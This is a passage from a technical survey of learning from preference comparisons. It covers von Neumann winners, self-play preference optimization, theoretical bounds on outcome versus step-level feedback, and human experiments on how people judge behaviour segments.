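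Dudík and colleagues also examined how often the choice of winner matters, using sets of search rankers drawn from a collection of 136. When they simulated users looking for general information on a broad topic, the chance that a set had a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the sets grew. Zoghi and colleagues had found one in more than 97% of their subsets, so the frequency seems to depend heavily on the rankers and on how the simulated users click. In more than a million preference matrices, however, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three.

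### Policies that respond to a context

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, such as a search query, before each duel, and a policy maps each context to an action. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an option in the game. The von Neumann winner is a distribution over policies that wins at least half the time against any single policy, averaged over contexts.

The number of policies may be enormous, but one duel can provide evidence about many of them. Suppose the learner duels random pairs of actions. To estimate how policy $\pi$ fares against policy $\rho$, it looks at the rounds in which the random pair happened to match what the two policies would have chosen. With $K$ actions this happens in about one round in $K^2$, so it multiplies those results by $K^2$ and averages over all rounds. The same data serve every pair of policies, and the number of duels needed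 is of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. With two actions, a billion policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 9,500 duels ensure that no policy beats the learner's mixture more than 55% of the time, ignoring constants.

Most of the computation goes into finding the mixture. The algorithms repeatedly call an ordinary classification method to find the policy that does best on reweighted data. The more efficient algorithm needs about 2.6 million calls in this example, again ignoring constants.

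Dudík and colleagues also proved a regret bound for Sparring, the two-copy reduction; Ailon and colleagues had only conjectured one. Each copy runs Exp4.P, an algorithm that works even when an adversary picks the rewards. The bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$. Regret here measures how much better the best single policy would have done against the actions the learner chose. This version stores a weight for every policy, which is impractical with a billion policies.

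In all of this, the learner's choice has no effect on the next context. Because a robot's choices affect what it sees next, the opponent in the game has to be a whole course of action.

### Two players in separate copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues extend the game to many steps by giving each player its own copy of the environment, so neither can affect the other's states. Each player acts for a full episode. The judge then compares the two trajectories, and each player's payoff is its chance of winning. This is a Markov game, a Markov decision process with more than one player.

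Each player's actions in the game must depend only on what has happened in its own copy. A player who could watch the other copy could respond to the opponent's moves, as if playing rock-paper-scissors after seeing the opponent's hand. That strategy would be useless in the real task, where there is no opponent to watch. Wang and colleagues show that, under this restriction, any pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone gives two von Neumann winners for the original task.

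The game is easier when the judge looks only at the final states, as someone might judge a cleaning job by how the kitchen looks afterwards. After each episode, the winner gets a reward of 1 at the last step and the loser gets 0. Both get 0 at all earlier steps. Against a fixed opponent, each final state has a certain chance of winning, so a player can compute Q-values by working backwards from the end. But the opponent keeps learning, which changes these chances, so each player runs an algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes.

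For small problems, this takes about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with one comparison each. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. PPS needs about 200,000 comparisons for a problem of this size, but it requires a simulator and an assumption that rules out cycles. For large problems with linear structure and $d$ features, Wang and colleagues' bound is $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. With 10 features and the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$, it is about $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is too large to help judge what is practical.

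When the judge considers the whole trajectory, the best next action can depend on everything that happened before it, as it did for the kitchen robot that had already broken a dish. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for this case, which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and of the judge. They bound the number of episodes it needs, but they claim efficient computation only when the judge considers just the final state, and only in small or linear problems. They leave open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find the von Neumann winner.

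### One learner against its own recent attempts

Swamy and colleagues show that a single learner can play the game against itself. If two identical copies of an algorithm play each other, each action has the same expected payoff for both copies because the game is symmetric. The copies therefore make the same update and remain identical, so there is no need to store the second one. The average of all the learner's policies approaches a von Neumann winner at the same rate as the algorithm's average regret shrinks.

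Their method is called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). A separate method for language models has almost the same name and also seeks the equilibrium of a game between policies. It comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. The method of Swamy and colleagues for trajectories works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
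2. Have the judge compare the new trajectory with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100 of them.
3. Compute the trajectory's reward as its share of wins minus its share of losses.
4. Divide the reward by the number of steps and give every step an equal part.
5. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then add the new trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest.

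A trajectory that beats 80 of the last 100 gets a reward of 0.6. If it has 50 steps, each step gets 0.012. As the policy improves, the queue fills with better trajectories, so the same behaviour gets a lower reward.

Splitting the reward equally doesn't change which policy is best, since the parts add up to the original reward. But it credits every action in a winning trajectory, like the crude rule in the three-step example, which kept rewarding the wrong action at step 3. That rule failed because it was applied to only two trajectories. If the learner chooses every action at random, and the choice at step 1 makes no difference, trajectories that end in R win 54.7% of their comparisons and those that end in L win 45.3%. R then correctly gets more credit than L, but only because the learner varies its actions and averages over many episodes.

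A step's reward also depends on the rest of the trajectory, but standard algorithms estimate future reward from the current state alone, which may not contain enough information. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that the equal split made learning much faster in practice.

The theoretical version of SPO comes with a guarantee for whole trajectories. It keeps separate action probabilities for every possible history and raises the probability of actions that lead to more wins against the current policy. After $T$ rounds, the average policy is within

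$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{T}}$$

of a von Neumann winner. With 5 steps and 4 actions, about 55,000 rounds ensure that no policy beats it more than 55% of the time. Each round assumes exact knowledge of how every action would fare after every history, however, so the number of real episodes would be far larger.

### Experiments with cyclic and ordinary preferences

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a method that trains a reward model on the same kind of comparisons and keeps updating it during training. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program supplied all the comparisons.

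The first test of SPO was a choice among three options with cyclic preferences, where the von Neumann winner can be calculated exactly. Averaged over training, SPO's choices matched it almost perfectly. The reward model method typically ended up choosing only one option.

The next test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge compared the robots' final positions, preferring one up to 45 degrees further around a circle than its rival's, and one further from the centre, up to a distance of 10. Every direction loses to another slightly ahead of it, so a good mixture spreads its choices evenly around the circle. During training, SPO's robot swept through full circles with a radius of about 10. The even spread came from averaging over training, and the theorem also applies to that average. The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data,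 and in a cyclic problem some other policy will usually beat it.

In ordinary control tasks, where the judge preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model method. This is surprising, because when each step has a true reward, a reward model should have the advantage of showing which steps mattered. But the reward model method lacked some common improvements, such as averaging several models and choosing informative comparisons, so a stronger version might have done better.

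When the program reversed some of its answers at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model method in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to SPO having no model to average out the errors.

SPO had a clearer advantage in a task where the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the episode below a limit. A robot that earned reward at a steady rate could earn at most four times the limit over the episode. SPO consistently exceeded this by earning more in the first three quarters and then slowing down, while the reward model method often struggled to do so. The reward model scored each step separately, so it could not directly represent a limit on a total.

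SPO used about 1 million comparisons in the tasks with ordinary preferences, and the reward model method used 2.5 million. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per choice, so 1 million comparisons would take a person at least 35 days without a break. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a model on human comparisons to act as the judge, but they didn't test this.

### Whether winning is the right goal

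Comparisons provide enough information to identify the von Neumann winner, but they may not provide enough to maximise expected return. If the judge never errs, for example, they may not reveal whether A's best return is 9 or 900. The von Neumann winner also has the advantage that if two groups share one, it remains a von Neumann winner when a designer combines their data. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that no other rule satisfies both this condition and a related one about similar options.

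The main objection to the von Neumann winner is that it gives very little weight to rare large losses. Suppose one policy for a surgical robot scores 10 in 99 operations out of 100 and −10,000 in the other, while a second policy always scores 9. The first policy wins 99% of comparisons and is the von Neumann winner, although its average score is about −90. Fitting scores to the comparisons wouldn't reliably fix this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trajectory that trails by 20 already loses almost every time, so its results look the same as if it trailed by 10,000. The designer would have to account for the size of the loss in some other way, such as a separate safety limit.

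Swamy and colleagues state that the von Neumann winner is the best policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues add that transitions must be deterministic, and the example of the risky and safe policies shows why. In that example, the returns explain every comparison, but the von Neumann winner is the safe policy, which earns a tenth as much as the risky one. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, the policy whose trajectory has the highest score wins or ties every contest, so it is also a von Neumann winner.

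Another objection is that the result may be a random mixture. Varying recommendations may be fine for a website, especially if its users disagree. A hospital would find it harder to justify giving identical patients different treatments at random. The guarantee of winning at least half the time also applies only on average over the draws. In the four-arm example, the learner plays D a tenth of the time, and D loses to B 90% of the time. Mixing can also lower the average return. When A's best return is 900, always playing A gives an average return of 302, but the von Neumann winner plays A only a third of the time and averages 104.

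## What theory says is lost when only whole trajectories are judged

When a judge only compares two whole trajectories, the learner loses information in two ways. It gets one answer per episode instead of one for each of the $H$ steps, and that answer is a comparison instead of a number. Theorists isolate the first loss by comparing outcome feedback, a single number per trajectory that equals the return on average, with process feedback, a number for every step. Replacing the outcome's number with a comparison adds the second loss.

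### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

The simplest case to analyse is a fixed dataset, where the learner can't collect more trajectories and depends on what the data cover. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the data come from a policy that acts at random. Each action appears half the time at every step, but any particular sequence of 20 actions appears on average once in 1,048,576 trajectories. The usual measure of coverage applies to single steps. Let $p$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ visits a given state at a given step and takes a given action there, and let $q$ be the same probability for $\mu$, the policy that produced the data. The coefficient $C_{sa}$ is the largest value of $p/q$ over all steps, states and actions, so a small value means good coverage. In the example, $C_{sa}$ is at most 2 for any policy, while the same ratio for whole trajectories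 can reach about a million.

With process feedback, the learner only needs data that covers single steps, because it can estimate each step's reward separately. Outcome feedback seems to require data that covers whole trajectories. A reward model fitted to totals can be wrong at every step and still be right about every trajectory in the data if the errors cancel. It might then misjudge a new policy that combines steps whose errors don't cancel.

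Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this can't go very wrong. Let $f(s,a)$ be the reward model's error at one step and $f(\tau)$ its total error on trajectory $\tau$. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[f(\tau)^2\right] \le H^3\, C_{sa}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[f(\tau)^2\right].$$

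The reason is that the data policy chooses its actions from the current state, regardless of how it got there. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway by two routes and leave it by two others. The data contain all four combinations. If the model is right about all four totals, its errors on the two routes in must be equal, say +0.3 each, and those on the two routes out must both be −0.3. If the errors on the way in differed, no single error on the way out could cancel both. The model is therefore right about any policy that goes through the doorway, although it may be wrong about every step. The proof extends this argument to every step of a long trajectory. If the errors before or after a state vary a lot, that state must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits such states at most $C_{sa}$ times as often as the data policy does.

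*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) gives a simpler proof and a tighter bound. It reduces the factor $H^3$ to $H$ for the average error, which is what matters when estimating a policy's value.

The lemma justifies fitting step rewards to the totals in half of the data, using them to label the steps in the other half, and then running any algorithm designed for process feedback. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value after $n$ trajectories is at most of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$, apart from a factor that depends on the number of candidate reward functions. This version needs data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A pessimistic version, which uses cautious value estimates in poorly covered states, only needs data that cover the best policy.

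The doorway argument requires different trajectories to pass through the same state. In a language model that writes one token at a time, the state is all the text so far, so once two texts differ, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of steps is then essentially the same as coverage of trajectories, so the lemma gives no benefit.

### The price of a single label

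Ren and Xie worked out exactly how much is lost when the dataset is fixed. Their algorithm, Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic (OPAC), repeatedly chooses a reward function and a Q-function that together fit the trajectory labels, satisfy the equation linking Q-values at successive steps, and give the current policy the lowest estimated return the data allow. Each time, it then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, OPAC gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after about $H^4C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, provided that its candidate functions include the true ones. With rewards scaled the same way, the bound of Jia and colleagues is $H^5C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$.

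No algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general, even when the transitions are already known. The proof uses a chain with one state per step and two actions. At every step, one action has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner must find out which is which. The data policy chooses actions at random, and each trajectory gets a label of either $H$ or 0, with probabilities that make the label's average equal to the trajectory's return.

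Changing one action changes the probability that the label is $H$ by only $\Delta/H$, and detecting this takes about $H^2/\Delta^2$ trajectories. A learner with fewer trajectories has to guess, so it picks the wrong action at a substantial fraction of the steps and incurs a loss of order $H\Delta$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$, so the learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

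Much of this cost comes from how coarse the label is. The same calculation for other kinds of feedback in the chain gives the following orders, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Feedback | Trajectories | With $H = 20$, $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |
| The sum of those rewards | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,000 |
| One label of 0 or $H$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 |

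A pass-or-fail label is about 20 times as expensive here as a count of the steps that paid off, although both are outcome feedback.

Process feedback needs more trajectories on some problems than on the chain. Ren and Xie cite an earlier proof that it can need at least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so in the worst case outcome feedback needs a factor of $H$ more trajectories. But process feedback also requires $H$ labels per trajectory, which brings its total to at least $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels. If a judge charges the same for every label, labelling each step may save no money in the worst case. It does reduce the number of trajectories, which matters when each one requires a patient or a run on a real robot.

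### Making step labels from outcomes

A learner that can restart the environment from any state can produce its own process feedback. It estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$ by averaging the outcomes of many rollouts that start with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow a fixed policy $\mu$. Some methods use this estimate as the reward for the step. Others use the advantage, $A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than what $\mu$ does on average in that state.

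Jia and colleagues proved that advantages, unlike Q-values, are safe to use as rewards. Suppose action X earns nothing now and 0.6 at the next step, while Y earns 0.7 now and nothing later, so Y is better. The Q-values for X are 0.6 at both steps, which add up to 1.2, while those for Y add up to 0.7. A learner that maximises this total picks X because it counts the same 0.6 twice. If the policy $\mu$ picks X and Y equally often, their advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, and the second step adds nothing to either, so Y has the higher total.

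The advantages that a policy collects always add up, on average, to its return minus the return of $\mu$. Since the return of $\mu$ is fixed, a policy that maximises the expected sum of advantages also maximises expected return, even if $\mu$ is a bad policy. The advantage estimates must be accurate in every state that a new policy might visit.

### Exploring with one number per episode

A learner that collects its own data must find informative states before it knows what any step is worth. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty by the coverability $C_{cov}$, which is the value of $C_{sa}$ for the hardest policy to cover under the best possible dataset. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, $C_{cov}$ is at most $SA$, because data spread evenly over all state-action pairs keeps $C_{sa}$ within that bound for every policy.

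Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a reward function and a Q-function together, favouring pairs that fit the past outcomes, agree with each other and promise a high return.
2. Take the policy that follows the chosen Q-function.
3. Run $H$ episodes. In episode $h$, follow the new policy for $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.

Successive episodes differ only in which policy chooses the action at one step, so the difference in their average outcomes gives information about that step. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about $C_{cov}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the function classes. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is at most about a million episodes. An algorithm that sees the reward at every step needs about $1/H$ as many.

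The first step of each round is generally too hard to compute exactly. When transitions are deterministic, each step's reward equals its Q-value minus the value of the next state. The learner can then predict outcomes from the Q-function alone, so it needs no separate reward model and the search is much simpler.

The guarantee also holds when the judge compares each of the $H$ episodes with one that follows the reference policy throughout. Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of the rewards, so the algorithm looks for the largest improvement over the reference policy instead of the highest return. The number of episodes grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor that depends on how sharply the judge distinguishes between episodes.

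### Why fitting the reward first can fail

It would be simpler to fit a reward model to the outcomes and then explore as if it were correct. This is close to the classic two-stage design of learning from human feedback. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which it never finds the best policy. Both actions earn the same at step 1, and the learner is considering two reward functions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B | Return with A | Return with B |
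|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If every episode so far has ended with B, both functions fit the data perfectly. If the fitting procedure picks the wrong one, B looks like the best action, so the learner keeps choosing it and never sees an episode that contradicts the model. An optimistic learner that chooses the reward and the Q-function together avoids this, because the true rewards also fit the data and predict 0.40 for A. The learner tries A, receives 0.40, and can discard the wrong rewards.

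The loss is only 0.01, and the example needs the tie to go the wrong way every time. Random exploration would also fix it here, since the learner only has to try A occasionally. In a long task, though, finding the informative sequence by chance may take far too long.

### When the sum hides the answer

Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem that process feedback makes easy and outcome feedback makes practically impossible. The learner chooses a direction $a$ from a long list of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. One direction on the list, $v$, is the right one. The next state records the choice, and the second action has no effect. The average rewards are

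$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + a\cdot v + \max(0,\, a\cdot v - b)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a\cdot v\right].$$

The second reward shows how close the guess was. With process feedback, the learner can fit a linear model to this reward and find a nearly optimal policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

When the two rewards are added, the terms $a\cdot v$ cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[2 + \max(0,\, a\cdot v - b)\right].$$

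The list is spaced so that $a\cdot v$ is at most $b$ for every wrong direction, so every wrong guess returns exactly 2/3 on average, however close it is to the right one. Only the right direction returns more. Comparisons don't help, because any two wrong directions have the same average return, and the learner can do no better than try the directions one at a time. With $b = 2/3$, the right direction returns about 0.78 and the list can hold $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, which is about 640 million when $d = 100$.

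This doesn't contradict the guarantee for exploration. Each direction leads to its own state, so the coverability equals the length of the list and the bound is just as large. The learner with process feedback succeeds by using the linearity of the second reward. The total is not a linear function of known features, so a learner that sees only the total can't do this, and the earlier regret bounds for linear scores don't apply.

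### When every step has to succeed

In all of these problems, the return is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider outcomes that combine the steps in other ways. The worst of these is the all-success objective, under which a trajectory counts as 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A proof is an example, since a single invalid step ruins it.

They return to the chain with two actions per step, but now one action at each step succeeds and the other fails. Random data contain a success once in $2^H$ trajectories, which is once in 1,048,576 when $H = 20$. All the other trajectories get a 0, whether they failed at one step or at twenty. The theorem states that any learner with $n$ trajectories has an expected shortfall, on some version of the chain, of at least

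$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Getting below 1/8 at $H = 20$ therefore takes more than 262,144 trajectories. With process feedback, a single trajectory would be enough, because each step's label shows which of its two actions is right.

Coverage of single steps is still 2, as in the additive chain, but it no longer helps. An action changes a product only when all the other actions are right, whereas it changes a sum regardless of them. Exploring wouldn't help much either, since every wrong sequence looks the same.

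The result depends heavily on the data coming from random actions. If the policy that collected the data chose the correct action 90% of the time at each step, 12% of its 20-step trajectories would succeed, and a few dozen successes would be enough to identify the correct action at every step. The chance of success would still shrink exponentially with the length of the task, but much more slowly than with random actions.

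Many other objectives lie between sums and products, and Ren and Xie identify two quantities that must both stay moderate for their method to work. The first is the ratio of how much two candidate reward functions differ at individual steps to how much they differ in the outcomes they predict. In the all-success chain, this ratio reaches $H\,2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million at $H = 20$. The second makes the same comparison with the targets the learner uses when it works backwards through the steps, and it is always 1 for sums. Ren and Xie also assume the learner knows the rule for combining steps.

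### How much a comparison reveals

A comparison can be more informative than a numerical label. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge compares two random trajectories in the additive chain, using hidden scores equal to their average returns. By the calculation behind the table, learning then takes about $8H^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, or 800 in the example, compared with 40,000 trajectories when each is labeled 0 or 20. Comparisons need fewer trajectories here because the trajectories in that chain have nearly equal returns.

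The information a comparison gives about the difference in scores is proportional to the slope of the logistic function at that difference. The slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Telling a lead of 1 from a tie takes about 19 comparisons. Telling a lead of 10 from a lead of 9 takes about 80,000, because the learner has to wait for the weaker trajectory to win, which happens once in 22,000 comparisons at a lead of 10 and once in 8,100 at a lead of 9.

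General guarantees must cover the most lopsided pair of trajectories that could occur. Ren and Xie fit the rewards with a logistic curve instead of least squares and obtain the same leading rate for comparisons as for numerical feedback, up to constants of the comparison model. But the main constant depends on the curve's smallest slope over all possible differences in return, and those differences grow with the horizon $H$. If the judge's hidden scores equal the returns, the constant multiplies the number of trajectories by about 44,000 at $H = 10$ and by nearly a billion at $H = 20$. With a less discerning judge, whose scores are a fraction of the returns, the slope stays larger but each step affects the odds less. Even at the best fraction, the constant is about $4.6H^2$, so the guarantee for comparisons is of order $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ at best. This is an upper bound, and the chain shows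 that some problems need far fewer trajectories.

The other results have similar constants. In the exploration algorithm of Chen and colleagues, where returns lie between 0 and 1, the constant is about 30 if scores can differ by 1 and about 19 million if they can differ by 10. This constant grows roughly with the square of the inverse slope, as does the bound for the Preference-to-Reward Interface of Wang and colleagues.

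Jia and colleagues describe this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid it by choosing its opponents well. If the opponent is always a weak reference policy, the learner soon wins nearly every comparison and can no longer tell a good response from an excellent one. The paper's algorithm trains against a fixed opponent for a while, then makes the improved policy the next opponent, and repeats. As long as a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{max}$ times its shortfall in win probability, where $R_{max}$ is the range of the rewards. The number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially with that range instead of exponentially. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online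 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also measures regret in win probability for this reason.

The proof covers single responses to a prompt, so it does not address credit assignment over many steps. The multi-step comparison algorithm described above uses a fixed reference policy as the opponent, which leads to lopsided results. With a fixed dataset, the learner can't choose opponents. It can still estimate a large difference from several small ones, but only if the data include trajectories of intermediate quality.

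### Which assumptions decide the cost

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than process feedback, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. But Chen and colleagues prove exponential gaps between the two, as do Ren and Xie. These results are consistent because their assumptions differ. A task must meet every condition in the middle column that applies to it, and may lose the guarantee if it fails even one.

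| | Polynomial cost | Exponential cost or no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| How steps combine | The outcome is the sum of step rewards | Every step must succeed, and the data rarely contain a success |
| Fixed data | Many trajectories pass through the same states, and the data cover the best policy's actions there | Each state contains the whole history, so covering steps means covering trajectories |
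| Exploration | One modest dataset could cover every policy | Policies lead to exponentially many different states, and only the shape of the step rewards would guide the search |
| Reward model during exploration | The learner chooses it together with the Q-function | The learner fits it first and then trusts it |
| Comparisons | Hidden scores are close, or for single responses the opponent improves with the learner | Scores differ widely and the opponent stays weak |

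## Studies of how people compare behaviour

Most of the guarantees above assume that a judge adds up the reward in whatever the learner shows. This is plausible for whole trajectories, because nothing more can happen once the episode is over, but less plausible for a two-second clip. Someone who watches a robot reach for a cloth probably gives it credit for the wiping that comes next. A learner that treats such answers as sums of reward will then attribute reward to the reaching itself. One group of researchers ran the main experiments that test this on people, using small grid worlds in which they knew the true reward.

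### Three ways to score a segment

The models in these studies all put a score for each segment into the Bradley–Terry formula, and they differ only in the score. Take a segment with actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{L-1}$ that passes through states $x_0, \ldots, x_L$. Its partial return is the sum of its rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(x_t, a_t).$$

The regret preference model, from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, scores a segment by how far each action fell short of the best one available:

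$$-\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\left[V^*(x_t) - Q^*(x_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and Q-value under the best policy. Each bracket is zero for a best action and positive for any other, so a faultless segment scores 0 and all others score less. The sum of the brackets is the segment's shortfall. (The researchers call it regret, but it has nothing to do with the regret of a bandit learner.) When transitions are deterministic, the values in the middle cancel and the shortfall becomes

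$$V^*(x_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(x_t,a_t) + V^*(x_L)\Big].$$

An end-state value model keeps the part in brackets and ignores the starting state. It scores a segment by its partial return plus $V(x_L)$, the reward expected after the segment ends. Versions of this model differ in how they define $V$. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) lets it be whatever the judge believes, right or wrong. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses the Q-value of the last step under the policy that produced the segment, because a judge may not know the best policy but can guess how the robot on the screen will continue.

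Suppose a robot gets 3 for reaching a goal and 1 for picking up a coin, loses 1 for bumping into furniture, and moves for free. There are four clips:

- In clip A, it walks along a corridor and stops beside the goal.
- In clip B, it starts in the same place but drops into a pit, takes a coin and can't get out.
- In clip C, it starts in the pit and takes the only coin there.
- In clip D, it starts beside the goal, bumps into a table and is still beside the goal at the end.

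| Clip | Best total available at the start | Partial return | Value of end state | Partial return plus end value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Partial return gives B a 73% chance of being preferred to A. The other two models both give A an 88% chance, and their predictions match because A and B start in the same state. For the second pair, the end-state model predicts a preference for D, which finishes in a much better place, while the regret preference model predicts a preference for C, because the robot in the pit did all it could.

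The models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return and leaves its owner in a good state, but buying it was still a bad decision given the expected return. The regret preference model evaluates only the decision, because $Q^*$ averages over possible outcomes.

### The delivery experiment

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested the first two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10×10 grid. The instructions described all gains and losses as money. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1, or 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

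The researchers recruited 143 people. They dropped 58 for poor answers to a quiz about the task, and another 35 for preferring a segment that hit a sheep over one that didn't. That is a large share, but I see no obvious way for the sheep rule to favour either model, since both include the loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate the probability each model assigned to every answer. They measured fit by the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the person's choice. The last column below converts this average back into a typical probability.

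| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret preference model | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret preference model fits better, although neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because people could answer "same", and no model can score better than even odds on those answers. The study also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between them may be smaller for ordinary clips.

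In the weighted mix, if partial return has a weight of 1, the value of the end state gets 0.94 and the value of the starting state gets −0.53. These last two weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret preference model, and 1 and 0 under an end-state value model. So people counted future value almost as heavily as the reward within the segment, and they corrected for a good starting position about half as much as the regret preference model requires. Their answers seem to lie about midway between the two models, and both describe them better than partial return does.

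Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, did not improve the fit of any of these models.

The choice of model made less difference to the resulting policies. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret preference model did so more often. However, with only the first batch of answers, partial return produced policies worse than random driving, and the researchers collected a second batch specifically to fix this. The new pairs included segments that ended at different times, which show whether an extra step is good or bad. Segments of equal length can't show this, as in the maze where adding a constant to every reward reversed the best policy.

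### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to get people to compare behaviour the way a preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the same delivery task. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they tried to push towards one model.

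| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's score | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught the score, then switched to a different task | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

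Displaying the score worked even though nobody told people to use it, but it isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate the score would already have the reward function. Teaching is more realistic, but the lesson in calculating shortfalls didn't carry over to a new task with a spaceship in place of the van. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement. Even without a lesson, the control group's answers fitted the regret preference model better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return.

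Rewording the question is the easiest method. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the group for partial return saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group for the regret preference model saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up with 10 people per group, the map had tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so good decisions did not always lead to good outcomes. The decision-making question again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the reward and where the van ended up. Its only significant effect was to move answers towards the regret preference model, which it was not designed to do.

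I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller experiments. The significance tests compare individual answers, but each group had only nine or ten people, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. All the participants had also just learned an explicit reward function, so these studies show how people turn known rewards into choices. People who judge a robot by their own standards might choose differently.

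Closer agreement with a preference model usually led to better learned rewards, with one exception. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, yet the rewards fitted to their answers performed worse than those fitted to the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what partial return leaves undetermined about the reward, so answers can match the learner's assumption and still lack the information required to learn the reward well.

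### Reading one kind of answer as another

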